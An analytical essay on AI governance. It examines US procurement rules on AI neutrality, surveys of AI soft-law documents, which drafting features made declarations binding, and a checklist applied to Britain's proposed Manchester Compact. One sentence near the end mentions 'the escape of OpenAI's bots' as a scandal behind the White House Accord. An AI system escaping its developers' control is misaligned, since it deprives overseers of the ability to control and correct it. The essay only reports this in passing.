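Both answers are defensible, and both could be true. But the order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI, so an official could treat the second answer as dogma. An official under a later president could just as easily call the first ideological, because it seems to treat occupation and hours as free choices. The truth-seeking principle doesn't settle the matter, since each answer omits something the other includes.

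Even if everyone agreed that an answer was slanted, the order's neutrality principle would apply only if the developer had built in that judgment intentionally. Many of the opinions in a model's answers come from its training data without anyone choosing them. The developer could also defend itself by publishing its system prompts or specifications, because the order requires the budget office to let sellers meet the transparency part of the principle that way. A developer might therefore be able to sell an openly slanted model.

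Unequal treatment is much easier to prove. An agency could ask a model for a speech in favour of higher tariffs and another against them, then compare the results. If the model writes one and refuses the other, the agency can show unequal treatment without a theory of neutrality. The budget office suggests such paired prompts as one way for sellers to test for bias.

The order's best examples are ones an agency could check. One image model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which is a factual error. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races, so it would fail a paired test of the same request for different races.

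Neither the guidance nor the final clause as Will quotes it sets a pass mark, such as a minimum number of pairs to test or a maximum acceptable difference. The Chinese standard does, although its political content is far more restrictive. GSA's switch to "reasonable efforts" helps sellers because they can defend themselves with records of what they tested and fixed, but "objectivity" is hardly clearer than "neutrality".

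### Why purchasing can bind a developer, and where it stops

The government would need a statute to impose neutrality on every developer, and that statute would face a serious constitutional challenge. It can impose neutrality on its own suppliers using its existing purchasing powers, provided a company is willing to sign, and contract law already supplies the remedies. Purchasing is therefore the fastest way for a president to turn a value declaration into a duty, but the duty covers only companies that want the government's business.

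The contract terms may not change what other customers get. GSA's March draft would have tested each system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could sell agencies a specially configured version and leave its public chatbot unchanged. Developers can also stop selling through GSA, and some companies warned in their comments that they might look for government work elsewhere.

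The legal basis can also be challenged. Palantir argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. GSA can therefore withdraw the clause more easily than a regulation.

A new president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. The budget office's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it. Clauses in signed contracts would remain in force until the parties changed them, but an administration that disliked them could choose not to enforce them.

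An administration can also use the same power for other purposes. The March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of their developers' own discretionary policies. Developers with rules against certain uses would have had to choose between those rules and the contract. Jenner & Block reports that GSA removed this provision in June.

### Free speech and the case for the principles

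The First Amendment limits the government much more when it regulates speech than when it pays for speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government stop clinics from counselling patients on abortion within a programme it funded. But in 2013 the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. In a 1996 case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised county officials, it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from being terminated in retaliation for their speech.

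A clause that covers only the model an agency uses is therefore fairly safe from legal challenge. An agency would have a much weaker case if it dropped a developer because of its public chatbot's answers or its chief executive's opinions. The order leaves some room for such a decision, since agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, and developers usually train one model for all their customers. Courts have also not settled whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

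Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a code for refusing to work with companies whose content officials dislike (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thinks an agency could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but he considers the final clause better balanced than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the fact that the principles had nearly disappeared from the clause, which she saw as a sign of how unworkable they were.

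The administration argues that the government should not pay for a tool that gives false answers to serve a social agenda. The order accepts that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and presents its rules as a buyer's specification. This argument is convincing for factual accuracy, because an agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions needs the answers to be right. It is less convincing for neutrality, because the only dogma the order names is one the president's opponents tend to favour. The budget office and GSA both later removed that example, which made the rule look more even-handed but left sellers less sure what it forbids.

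Hickok thinks the checks are too weak, while McSherry and Anex-Ries fear that officials will misuse them. Both concerns could be right, because a standard this vague is hard to enforce consistently, but a seller that can lose an agency's business at any moment has reason to avoid answers that the current administration might call ideological.

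## What surveys of AI governance documents show about binding force

India's schooling clause, the EU's ethics guidelines and China's socialist values are well known partly because they led to something. Studying only such cases can mislead because of selection bias. Suppose eight of ten declarations that became law contained a deadline. This would suggest that deadlines help only if they were less common in declarations that went nowhere, which a researcher who studied only the successes couldn't know. Surveys that count many documents reduce this problem because they include texts that nobody ever enforced.

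### The first wave, up to 2019

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University made the largest early count of soft law programmes for governing AI. In the Carnegie Council interview *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez explained that they wanted to find every such use of soft law, whatever the issue, institution or country. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* summarises their results. They ran a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists on a subject, and found 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019. They labelled each one with up to 107 variables and themes.

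Public bodies had created 36% of the programmes, or about 230. About 30% of all programmes publicly mentioned some mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

Even that 30% overstates legal force. Gutierrez and Marchant defined soft law as programmes that governments cannot directly enforce, so the mechanisms are things like committees, indicators and internal procedures, not government fines. A company that promised to set up an ethics committee could count even if the committee never met. The summary also gives no separate figure for government programmes, so it doesn't show whether governments planned for enforcement more often than companies did.

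About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, so most were less than three years old when the count ended. The EU passed its AI Act five years later.

### 382 provisions in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions instead of whole documents. It defines "middle powers" as places that carry weight in AI markets or rule-making but host no developer of the most capable models. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya.

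In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas, which were assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 cases where a complete search found no rule.

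Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half, and about half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. The 382 include provisions in bills that are not yet law. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted mandatory duties on developers, and the binding share would rise if those bills passed.

### When "should" is enforceable

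Schwab and colleagues recorded each document's legal status separately from the wording of its provisions. For recommendations, they also checked whether the issuing body has enforcement powers, regardless of the wording.

A science ministry and a central bank might both write that firms "should test AI models for bias before using them". Neither document is legally binding, but the central bank's sentence is "enforceable soft law" because the central bank can penalise a bank or withdraw its licence. If the ministry has no power to penalise anyone, its sentence is a non-enforceable recommendation. This distinction depends on the issuer's powers, so of the three scales of legal force, it measures delegation rather than obligation.

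| Type of provision | Number | Share of 382 |
|---|---|---|
| "Should", from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| "Should", from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| "Must" | 94 | 25% |
| Standing mandate, for example to monitor AI risks | 27 | 7% |
| "Shall not" and similar prohibitions | 64 | 17% |
| Duty to report | 9 | 2% |
| "May" | 7 | 2% |

Recommendations make up 181 of the provisions, nearly half. The "must" provisions, mandates, prohibitions and reporting duties add up to 194. Since only 85 provisions of any type are in binding law, at least 109 provisions sound compulsory but have no binding law behind them. Some are in unpassed bills. Others are in guidance, such as a Japanese guideline on government purchases of AI that contains many requirements but creates no legally enforceable duty. South Korea's ethics principles also sound compulsory without being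 legally binding.

The figure of 55 enforceable recommendations is probably too high. The team also asked what lay behind each recommendation, and by that measure only 32 had any enforcement route. These were "comply or explain" texts, which require firms to justify any departure from the advice. Another 56 recommendations were governments' commitments about their own future actions, and just over half of the 181 rested only on the issuer's authority to publish them. Schwab and colleagues don't explain why 23 recommendations count as enforceable by the first measure but not the second. One possible reason is that a body can have strong powers over some matters but none over the matter it is advising on.

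Five documents on financial services contain 15 of the 55. Their legal bases range from consumer protection to money laundering, so a shared statute can't explain their force. Schwab and colleagues attribute it to the relationship between the regulator and the firms. A bank is already on the supervisor's register and can expect questions at the next inspection if it ignores the guidance, so its licence links the guidance to sanctions.

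Sector-specific governance does little to bind AI developers. Of the 97 provisions in documents about a single sector, only 25 apply to the companies that provide AI. Only four of those call for evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none is enforceable. A financial supervisor can question a bank about its chatbot, but the company that trained the model holds no licence that the supervisor could withdraw.

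### Who has to test the models

Binding rules on evaluation are especially scarce. Of the 136 provisions the team found about testing or verifying AI, six are in binding law. In 90 of the 136, the party doing the testing may be testing its own system.

Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. In their detailed findings, they count one such duty, Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. That article only obliges companies to make efforts to have high-impact AI certified, so the abstract is right in substance. But the claim covers only the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, which leaves out the United States and China. China has mandatory tests for public chatbots.

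Prohibitions also tend not to apply to developers. The team counted 90 bans on particular uses of AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. A ban on a use, such as making sexual deepfakes, mostly binds the person who does it, while a ban on a capability would require the developer to make sure the model lacks that capability.

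Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order companies to change them. Governments have therefore built the expertise to test models faster than they have passed laws that would give the results any effect. Schwab and colleagues argue that a government could close this gap without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

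The exact percentages are only a rough guide. The team chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so they are not a representative sample. Each section of a document usually counts as one provision, so a law with many short sections scores higher than an equally strict law with a few long ones. The team also took its definitions partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. A language model proposed the entries for 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked every one against the original text.

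The survey also excludes court rulings and companies' voluntary commitments. A survey with the same rules would have missed the *Vishaka* guidelines and the White House pledges. It therefore measures how much binding law governments have written and leaves out other ways a value can come to bind a company.

### Declarations without teeth

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose models, so they left out most general statements of AI ethics. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) covers 54 such statements from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and nine from international actors such as the OECD and the G7. A single researcher recorded which principles each document listed.

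The review puts societal well-being, fairness and privacy at 100%, but this is the percentage of regions, not of declarations. Each of the four regions counts fully if more than half of its declarations include the principle. Europe, for example, counts fully for fairness, which appears in 75% of its declarations.

The author then sorts declarations into three tiers:

- Declarative texts list values but have no accompanying legislation, oversight body or duty to report on compliance.
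- Procedural texts add tools such as impact assessments, without legal enforcement. The EU's 2019 Guidelines are in this tier.
- Institutionalised texts have binding rules, an enforcement agency and penalties, as the AI Act does.

The review places most of the 54 texts in the lowest tier but gives no count. The appendix lists 33 national and regional texts, not 45, and some of them are not declarations, such as an Italian statute and a Chilean bill. Including a statute makes declarations look more enforceable than they are.

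The review lists three conditions that moved values from the lowest tier to the highest in the EU: political agreement among member states, existing methods for assessing AI, and national authorities with the power to impose sanctions. All three come from one success, so they are subject to the selection bias described above. The third is also part of what makes a text institutionalised, so it can't explain how a text became so. The second is the most informative, given the EU's trial of its assessment list, but it is not sufficient. Canada has had a scored questionnaire for assessing the government's own AI since 2019, yet its bill to regulate companies' AI lapsed in January 2025.

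### Do abstract nouns weaken a rule?

The wording of declarations may itself make them hard to enforce. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, studied 47 international documents, mostly non-binding. They used software to find words unusually common in these texts compared with a large collection of American English, then read the passages around the most important ones.

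Safety was the most prominent principle. Nine related words, such as "secure" and "protect", appeared 2,410 times in total. Human-centred AI and fairness came next. Of the 47 documents, 33 referred to international human rights law.

Qiu and Cheng also noticed that "protection" and "prevention" were far more frequent than "protect" and "prevent". In their view, this use of nouns in place of verbs, which linguists call nominalisation, presents data protection as something everybody has already agreed on. That helps governments to sign the same text, they think, but also makes the text ambiguous and so harder to enforce. This is plausible, because a regulator could not tell who had broken a rule such as "The protection of users' data is essential", which names no duty-bearer or action, whereas "Developers must protect users' data" names both.

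The study doesn't show that abstract nouns weaken these documents, because it has no data on enforcement. Qiu and Cheng also left out the AI Act because of its length, and their corpus contains few binding texts for comparison. Statutes are full of abstract nouns too, including the EU's data protection law, under which regulators have fined companies billions of euros. Enforceability probably depends on whether the text says somewhere who must do what. The wording may also be a symptom of weakness rather than its cause, since governments often keep a text vague on purpose.

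A document can be vague about the technology it covers and still be binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only five of their 20 binding documents define general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with 37 of the other 81. Drafters were thus more likely to define the technology when the definition had no legal effect. The 15 binding documents without a definition still bound someone, though often a platform or a court rather than a developer.

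### Following a value from one text to the next

Each of these surveys describes documents as they stood on one date. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating theirs after twelve months, which would catch bills that pass. It would still miss many values that become binding, because this often happens in a different document. For example, a researcher who checked the status of the EU's Ethics Guidelines every year would record no change, although the AI Act took over much of their content.

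References between documents could help trace such links. Schwab and colleagues found 36 documents that name another one in their sample. Where the two differ in legal force, the reference is almost always from guidance or a strategy to the statute behind it. This fits Danov's view that soft law is more than a stage before hard law, since much of it explains a law that already exists. But the method finds only explicit references, so it would miss a statute that borrowed from a declaration without naming it.

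Research on EU soft law in general has done more to track what happens to texts after publication. In a 2021 study of how national courts and civil servants use EU soft law, the political scientists Miriam Hartlapp and Andreas Hofmann concluded that its relation to hard law and the maturity of the policy both matter. If the same is true of AI, judges will probably pay more attention to guidance on the AI Act than to a free-standing declaration. However, the study is about use, and a judge can use a recommendation for years without any legislature enacting it.

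Hartlapp also worked with a larger team on a dataset that compares binding and non-binding EU acts across policy areas from 2004 to 2019. The dataset can show whether the EU came to rely more on soft law in a given field during that period, but counts of acts alone do not link a particular recommendation to a later directive with the same content.

To find out how often AI declarations become binding, researchers would have to take a complete list from one period and record what happened to each text, including those that had no visible effect on any law. Gutierrez and Marchant's 634 programmes would be a good starting list because most are now at least seven years old.

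## Which drafting features made a difference

Nobody has yet traced a complete list of AI declarations from publication to law, so the best evidence on drafting comes from comparing cases. The nine cases in the table aren't a random sample, and most of them led to something, so they are better evidence of how a feature works than of how often it works. The columns from "Named duty-bearer" to "Clause on court enforcement" describe the original text, and the next three describe the institutions around it, including any that lawmakers added later.

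| Case | Named duty-bearer | Verb used | Measurable content | Deadline | Clause on court enforcement | Body with power to interpret | Sanction link | Who may complain | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's schooling directive (1950) | The state | "Shall endeavour" | Free schooling to age 14 | Ten years | Bars it | Supreme Court | Right to life | Children, parents, groups acting for them | Constitutional right; quota in private schools |
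| UN texts on women's rights, used in *Vishaka* | States | "Shall" in the convention, "should" in the recommendation | List of harassing conduct | None | None | Supreme Court of India | Fundamental rights | Workers, NGOs | Rules for all employers, then a statute |
| Directive principles in Ireland, Nigeria, Ghana and the Philippines | Mostly the state | Mostly "shall" | Little | None | Bars it in Ireland and Nigeria | Courts, within limits | Other rights; in Nigeria, a corruption statute | Mostly people with a claim under another right | A few rulings that affect private parties |
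| UN Guiding Principles, used against Shell | Companies | "Should" | No figure for emissions | None | Creates no legal obligations | Dutch courts | Duty of care in the Civil Code | Environmental groups | Duty to limit emissions, no percentage; appeal pending |
| EU Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Mainly developers and deployers | "Should" | Some, such as a stop button | None | Not binding | None at first; now regulators and courts | None at first; now fines | Nobody at first; now anyone, to a regulator | AI Act; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
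| China's core socialist values | The state | "Champions" | None, until a standard set a 90% pass mark | None | None | Cyberspace Administration | Filing before release | Users, to regulators | Binds public chatbots |
| South Korea's ethics principles; Japan's duty to cooperate | Everyone involved with AI; companies | "Must" and "make efforts"; "must" | Little; none | None | South Korea's deny legal force | Ministries, by advice only | None | Nobody | No enforceable duty |
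| White House pledges (2023, 2026) | The signatories | "Commit" | Little, apart from hiring an auditor | None at first; dates added to the Accord in December 2026 | None | None | Possibly deception law | FTC, state attorneys general, investors | State laws cover part of the 2023 pledges; Accord untested |
| US neutrality principles (2025) | Agency heads, then sellers | "Shall" | No pass mark | For agencies only | No private right to sue | Contracting officers, then appeal boards and courts | Government contracts | The agency that buys | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy |

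The institutional columns match the results more closely than the wording does. The South Korean and Japanese texts are the only ones without any sanction link, and they have produced no enforceable duty. Part of this match is true by definition, since a duty without a sanction isn't called enforceable. The timing of the link is more informative. Indian constitutional petitions, the Dutch Civil Code, Chinese filing rules and American government contracts all existed before anyone connected a declaration to them. The EU had to create its penalties for AI, and its duty on human oversight still doesn't apply.

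### The wording

Naming companies helped most in the Shell case. The UN Guiding Principles address companies, so Dutch judges could use them to describe Shell's duties without first explaining how a norm for states could bind an oil company. But a declaration can also constrain companies without naming them. China's constitution addresses its values to the state alone, yet those values constrain chatbot developers far more than the White House pledges constrain the companies that signed them. A regulator can name companies later in its own rule, so naming them in the declaration matters more where courts are likely to be the ones to enforce it.

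The choice of verb matters little outside statutes. In India, a provision that used "endeavour" later became a constitutional right, while South Korea's reliability principle uses "must" but is not binding. Within a statute, however, the verb can decide a case. A Tokyo court held that Nomura Securities' separate tracks for men and women were lawful only until a ban replaced the statutory duty to make efforts.

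Some statistical evidence also suggests that strong wording matters. *The role of constitutions on poverty* (Minkler and Prakash, 2017) compares economic and social rights in the constitutions of 195 countries. Rights framed as directive principles had no association with poverty, while rights framed as enforceable law were associated with much lower poverty. The second result depends on an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect poverty only through the constitution's wording. An earlier version of the paper (2015) used British legal origin, which could also affect poverty through commercial law or the legacy of colonial rule, so the finding is suggestive at best. It also concerns duties on states, not companies.

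Measurable content made it easier to turn non-binding text into binding duties in India and the EU. Verma (1997), in *Vishaka & Ors vs State Of Rajasthan & Ors*, copied a UN committee's list of harassing conduct almost word for word, and the drafters of the AI Act adopted the stop button. In the Philippine logging case, even the vague phrase "healthful ecology" was enough to get the children a hearing, but the judges left open what the timber companies owed. The Dutch appeal judges could not settle the same question for Shell. Without a number, a court can recognise a duty but will struggle to order a company to do something specific.

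India's schooling directive set a deadline for reaching its goal, and the lead judge in 1993 built an argument on it. The deadlines in the American texts are for administrative steps, such as hiring an auditor or updating purchasing policies. The Indian case is also evidence against the value of deadlines, because the date passed in 1960 and nothing happened in court for 32 years. Legislatures can postpone even statutory deadlines, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

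Clauses against court enforcement limit who can enforce a text more reliably than they prevent enforcement altogether. Ireland's clause mostly kept judges from applying the principles it covers, but India's similarly worded clause did not. The American neutrality order gives private people no right to sue, but the government can still terminate a contract under it.

### The institutions around the wording

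The clearest example of an interpreting body making a difference is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which helped to turn the twelve abstract "core socialist values" into rules that companies can meet or fail to meet. But a body with the power to interpret may decline to use it. The Dutch appeal judges could have set a percentage by which Shell had to cut its emissions, but they thought the evidence was too thin.

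Two voluntary American texts from the Obama years make a fairly good matched pair for testing the effect of a link to sanctions. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares the Cybersecurity Framework that NIST published in 2014 with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012. In 2016 officials reorganized federal agencies' annual security audits around the framework's five functions. In 2017 an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and those that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets. This required no new law because the audits, the responsible officials and the budget process already existed.

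The government couldn't use its purchasing to enforce the privacy principles because, as Liu points out, it isn't Facebook's customer. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill that would have let the FTC enforce the principles, but nobody in Congress would sponsor it.

The comparison slightly overstates how binding the cybersecurity framework is. The framework became mandatory for federal agencies and, through procurement rules, for contractors, but private operators of power grids and pipelines may still ignore it. A formal link can also have very little effect, like the one between the *Vishaka* guidelines and India's rules on standing orders.

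Wide rights to complain helped in India. Abeyratne, in *The Right to Education in the Indian Constitution and Case Law*, describes a 1984 bonded labour case that began with an NGO's letter to the Supreme Court. The judges kept the case open to issue further orders and check whether officials obeyed. *Vishaka* also reached the Court through activists and NGOs. China is again the counterexample, since a regulator that wants to enforce a rule doesn't need complainants. Open courts also don't necessarily serve the people with the greatest need. The 2015 paper by Minkler and Prakash cites a count of 382 Indian court cases on health and education. Applicants won 81% of them, but the beneficiaries were lower-middle or middle class.

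### One sentence, improved in steps

Suppose a government begins with "AI should be transparent" and adds one feature at a time.

1. **"AI should be transparent."** Nobody can enforce this. A critic can't even name who has fallen short.
2. **Add a duty-bearer: "Developers should make their AI transparent."** There is still no penalty. But a journalist can ask a particular company what it has done, and someone suing a developer for negligence can offer the sentence as evidence of what careful developers do.
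3. **Change the verb to "must" and enact the sentence.** A court could now find a secretive developer in breach, if somebody has the right to bring a case. The judge would have to decide what transparency requires, and a developer that had published almost anything would have a decent defence.
4. **Add measurable content: "Developers must tell users, before the first exchange, that they are dealing with an AI."** The same court could enforce this with much less argument, because anyone can check it in a few seconds.
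5. **Add a deadline of 1 January 2028.** No court can act before that date, and afterwards a developer can't plead that it needed more time.
6. **Name a regulator that can inspect companies and rule on compliance.** The regulator can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit and publish what it finds. A company that doesn't mind the publicity can ignore the finding.
7. **Add a sanction link by making a breach an unfair practice under existing consumer law.** The regulator can now impose the fines in that law, and the company can appeal to a court.
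8. **Let any user or consumer group complain to the regulator, and sue if it does nothing.** Enforcement no longer depends on how keen the regulator is.

If the drafters then added a clause denying private people any right enforceable in court, they would undo most of step 8. The regulator could still fine a developer, but if it did not, a user could not challenge that.

A government could also go directly from step 2 to a sanction link, for instance by making transparency a condition of selling AI to ministries. Officials could then enforce the vague sentence at once, but they would also decide what it meant, so measurable content would mainly protect the developer. Making the sentence measurable also narrows it. A notice that users are talking to an AI is easy to enforce, but it covers only a small part of what most people mean by transparency.

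### Vague words help some enforcers more than others

Judges with a bill of rights can derive many specific rights from a vague word. Abeyratne traces India's rights to food, education, healthcare and shelter to *Francis Coralie Mullin*, a 1981 case in which the judges held that the right to life includes a right to live with dignity. An exact list of entitlements would have given them less room, and Verma could not have applied such a list to sexual harassment at work sixteen years later.

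A regulator that has to assess hundreds of products can't work out from a principle like dignity whether each one complies. China's regulators rely on pass marks, and the EU is waiting for technical standards. American procurement officials never found a way to measure neutrality, so they accepted reasonable efforts at accuracy instead.

Regulators do not always need numbers, however. The FTC has enforced a ban on "deceptive" practices since 1938 without a numerical threshold, because decades of cases have established roughly what the word covers. "Fairness" in AI has no comparable body of decisions outside discrimination law, so for now a regulator enforcing it would need either a threshold or a long time to build up cases.

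### What stronger wording costs

According to Abeyratne, the subcommittee on fundamental rights in India's Constituent Assembly wanted schooling to be an enforceable right, but the advisory committee moved it to the weaker directive principles. Nigeria's drafters also dropped limited court enforcement, and New York's governor had the toughest part of the RAISE Act removed before signing it. Strong texts can also draw objections from both sides. Industry objected to the 2015 privacy bill as a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

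Governments seeking signatures also have to choose between strict wording and wide support. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but after the United States pressed to leave companies out, the final text let each country choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. Soft wording doesn't guarantee signatures. The United States and Britain declined to sign the non-binding statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and British officials complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance.

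If drafters have to give something up, they probably lose least by giving up the binding verb. The Indian directive lost its place among the enforceable rights but kept its age limit and ten-year deadline, which the judges relied on in 1993. A text with a firm "must" but no definite content, such as Japan's duty to cooperate, is much less useful to a later judge or legislator.

### Explanations other than the wording

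The wording of India's schooling directive did not change between 1950 and 1993, so it can't explain why the judges changed their minds. Abeyratne points to the courts' failure to restrain the government during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. In the 1980s, a few Supreme Court judges then took a new approach that included wider access to the Court. Ireland had a similar list and clause, but judges there rarely used them. An assertive court is therefore probably the best single explanation of the Indian results, though the same Court left the uniform civil code alone and declined to order rules on AI.

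Organised litigants may also make a difference. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, report that constitutional rights to unionise, form political parties and practise religion are associated with better outcomes, while rights to free speech, education and healthcare are not. They suggest that unions, parties and churches have both the motive and the means to resist a government that violates their rights. People who hold a right individually first have to agree that the government has violated it and then find others willing to act. The finding on education and healthcare is in tension with Minkler and Prakash's, although the two studies use different outcomes and only Minkler and Prakash's abstract separates rights by the strength of their wording.

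This theory is about governments, but the problem it describes may be worse with AI companies. Loan applicants rejected by a biased model rarely know about one another, whereas the leading developers are few and well represented (Meta sent two senior advocates to an Indian hearing on deepfakes). Environmental groups overcame this kind of problem against Shell. A right to complain in a declaration will probably achieve more if an organisation can use it on other people's behalf.

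Public scandals seem to affect timing more than content. An alleged gang rape led to the *Vishaka* petition, but the definition of harassment came from an existing UN text. The spread of "nudification" apps probably explains why the EU banned them in 2026. A scandal can also produce a weak declaration. The escape of OpenAI's bots helped bring about the White House Accord, which contained no penalty.

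Drafters can choose to connect a declaration to an existing regulator, so the effect of having a regulator depends partly on drafting. But they can do this only where a regulator exists, which gives countries with strong banking or internet regulators an advantage that wording can't provide.

The best evidence that wording matters comes from comparing texts under the same institutions. India's courts treated provisions on schooling and the civil code differently, the Philippine Supreme Court did not treat ecology and economic self-reliance alike, and one South Korean ministry can enforce the labelling rule but not the ethics principle on transparency. The texts in each pair also differ in subject, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of wording. They suggest that institutions and politics mostly determine whether a declaration becomes enforceable, and that its wording helps determine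 which parts do.

### A checklist, applied to the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be a priority of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Other governments have yet to accept the Compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), so the answers below could change.

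| Question to ask of a new declaration | The proposed Compact |
|---|---|
| Whom does it name? | Developers, in two of the four guardrails, but governments would make the agreement |
| Could an outsider tell whether a company had complied? | Perhaps on incident reports, once there is a time limit |
| When must companies comply? | No date; the only target is agreement by the November 2027 summit |
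| Who decides what the words mean? | Nobody yet; Britain's AI Security Institute will publish standards for discussion |
| Which existing penalty could attach to it? | None so far |
| Who may complain, and to whom? | Not settled |
| Who has the motive and the means to press for more? | Parliament's human rights committee, which has called for an AI statute |

Given these answers, the Compact would not bind any developer. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, which they can decline. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI bill, and that the bill has no timetable. The EU also began with principles, but its incoming Commission president promised a law within months.

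The same government announcement covers the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which essential services would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or face fines, whereas AI developers would only be expected to be "quick to report incidents". California and New York have also set time limits for reporting AI incidents, mostly longer than 24 hours. If the institute's standards define an incident, set a time limit and specify who receives the report, any G20 government could copy them into its own law without waiting for the others. Business Quarter notes that the cyber bill already has mechanisms for adding requirements, although Burnham accepts that it doesn't fully cover AI.

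The need for signatures will favour weaker wording. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Liu reports that an American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit new models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Washington might accept voluntary checks by independent experts, but it is unlikely to sign a text that makes passing them a condition of release. China already requires developers to pass a regulator's tests, but it would probably resist foreign inspectors. The guardrail on incident reports therefore has the best chance of becoming a duty on developers, and the one on AI as a force for good has the worst, because no regulator could establish that a company had breached it.
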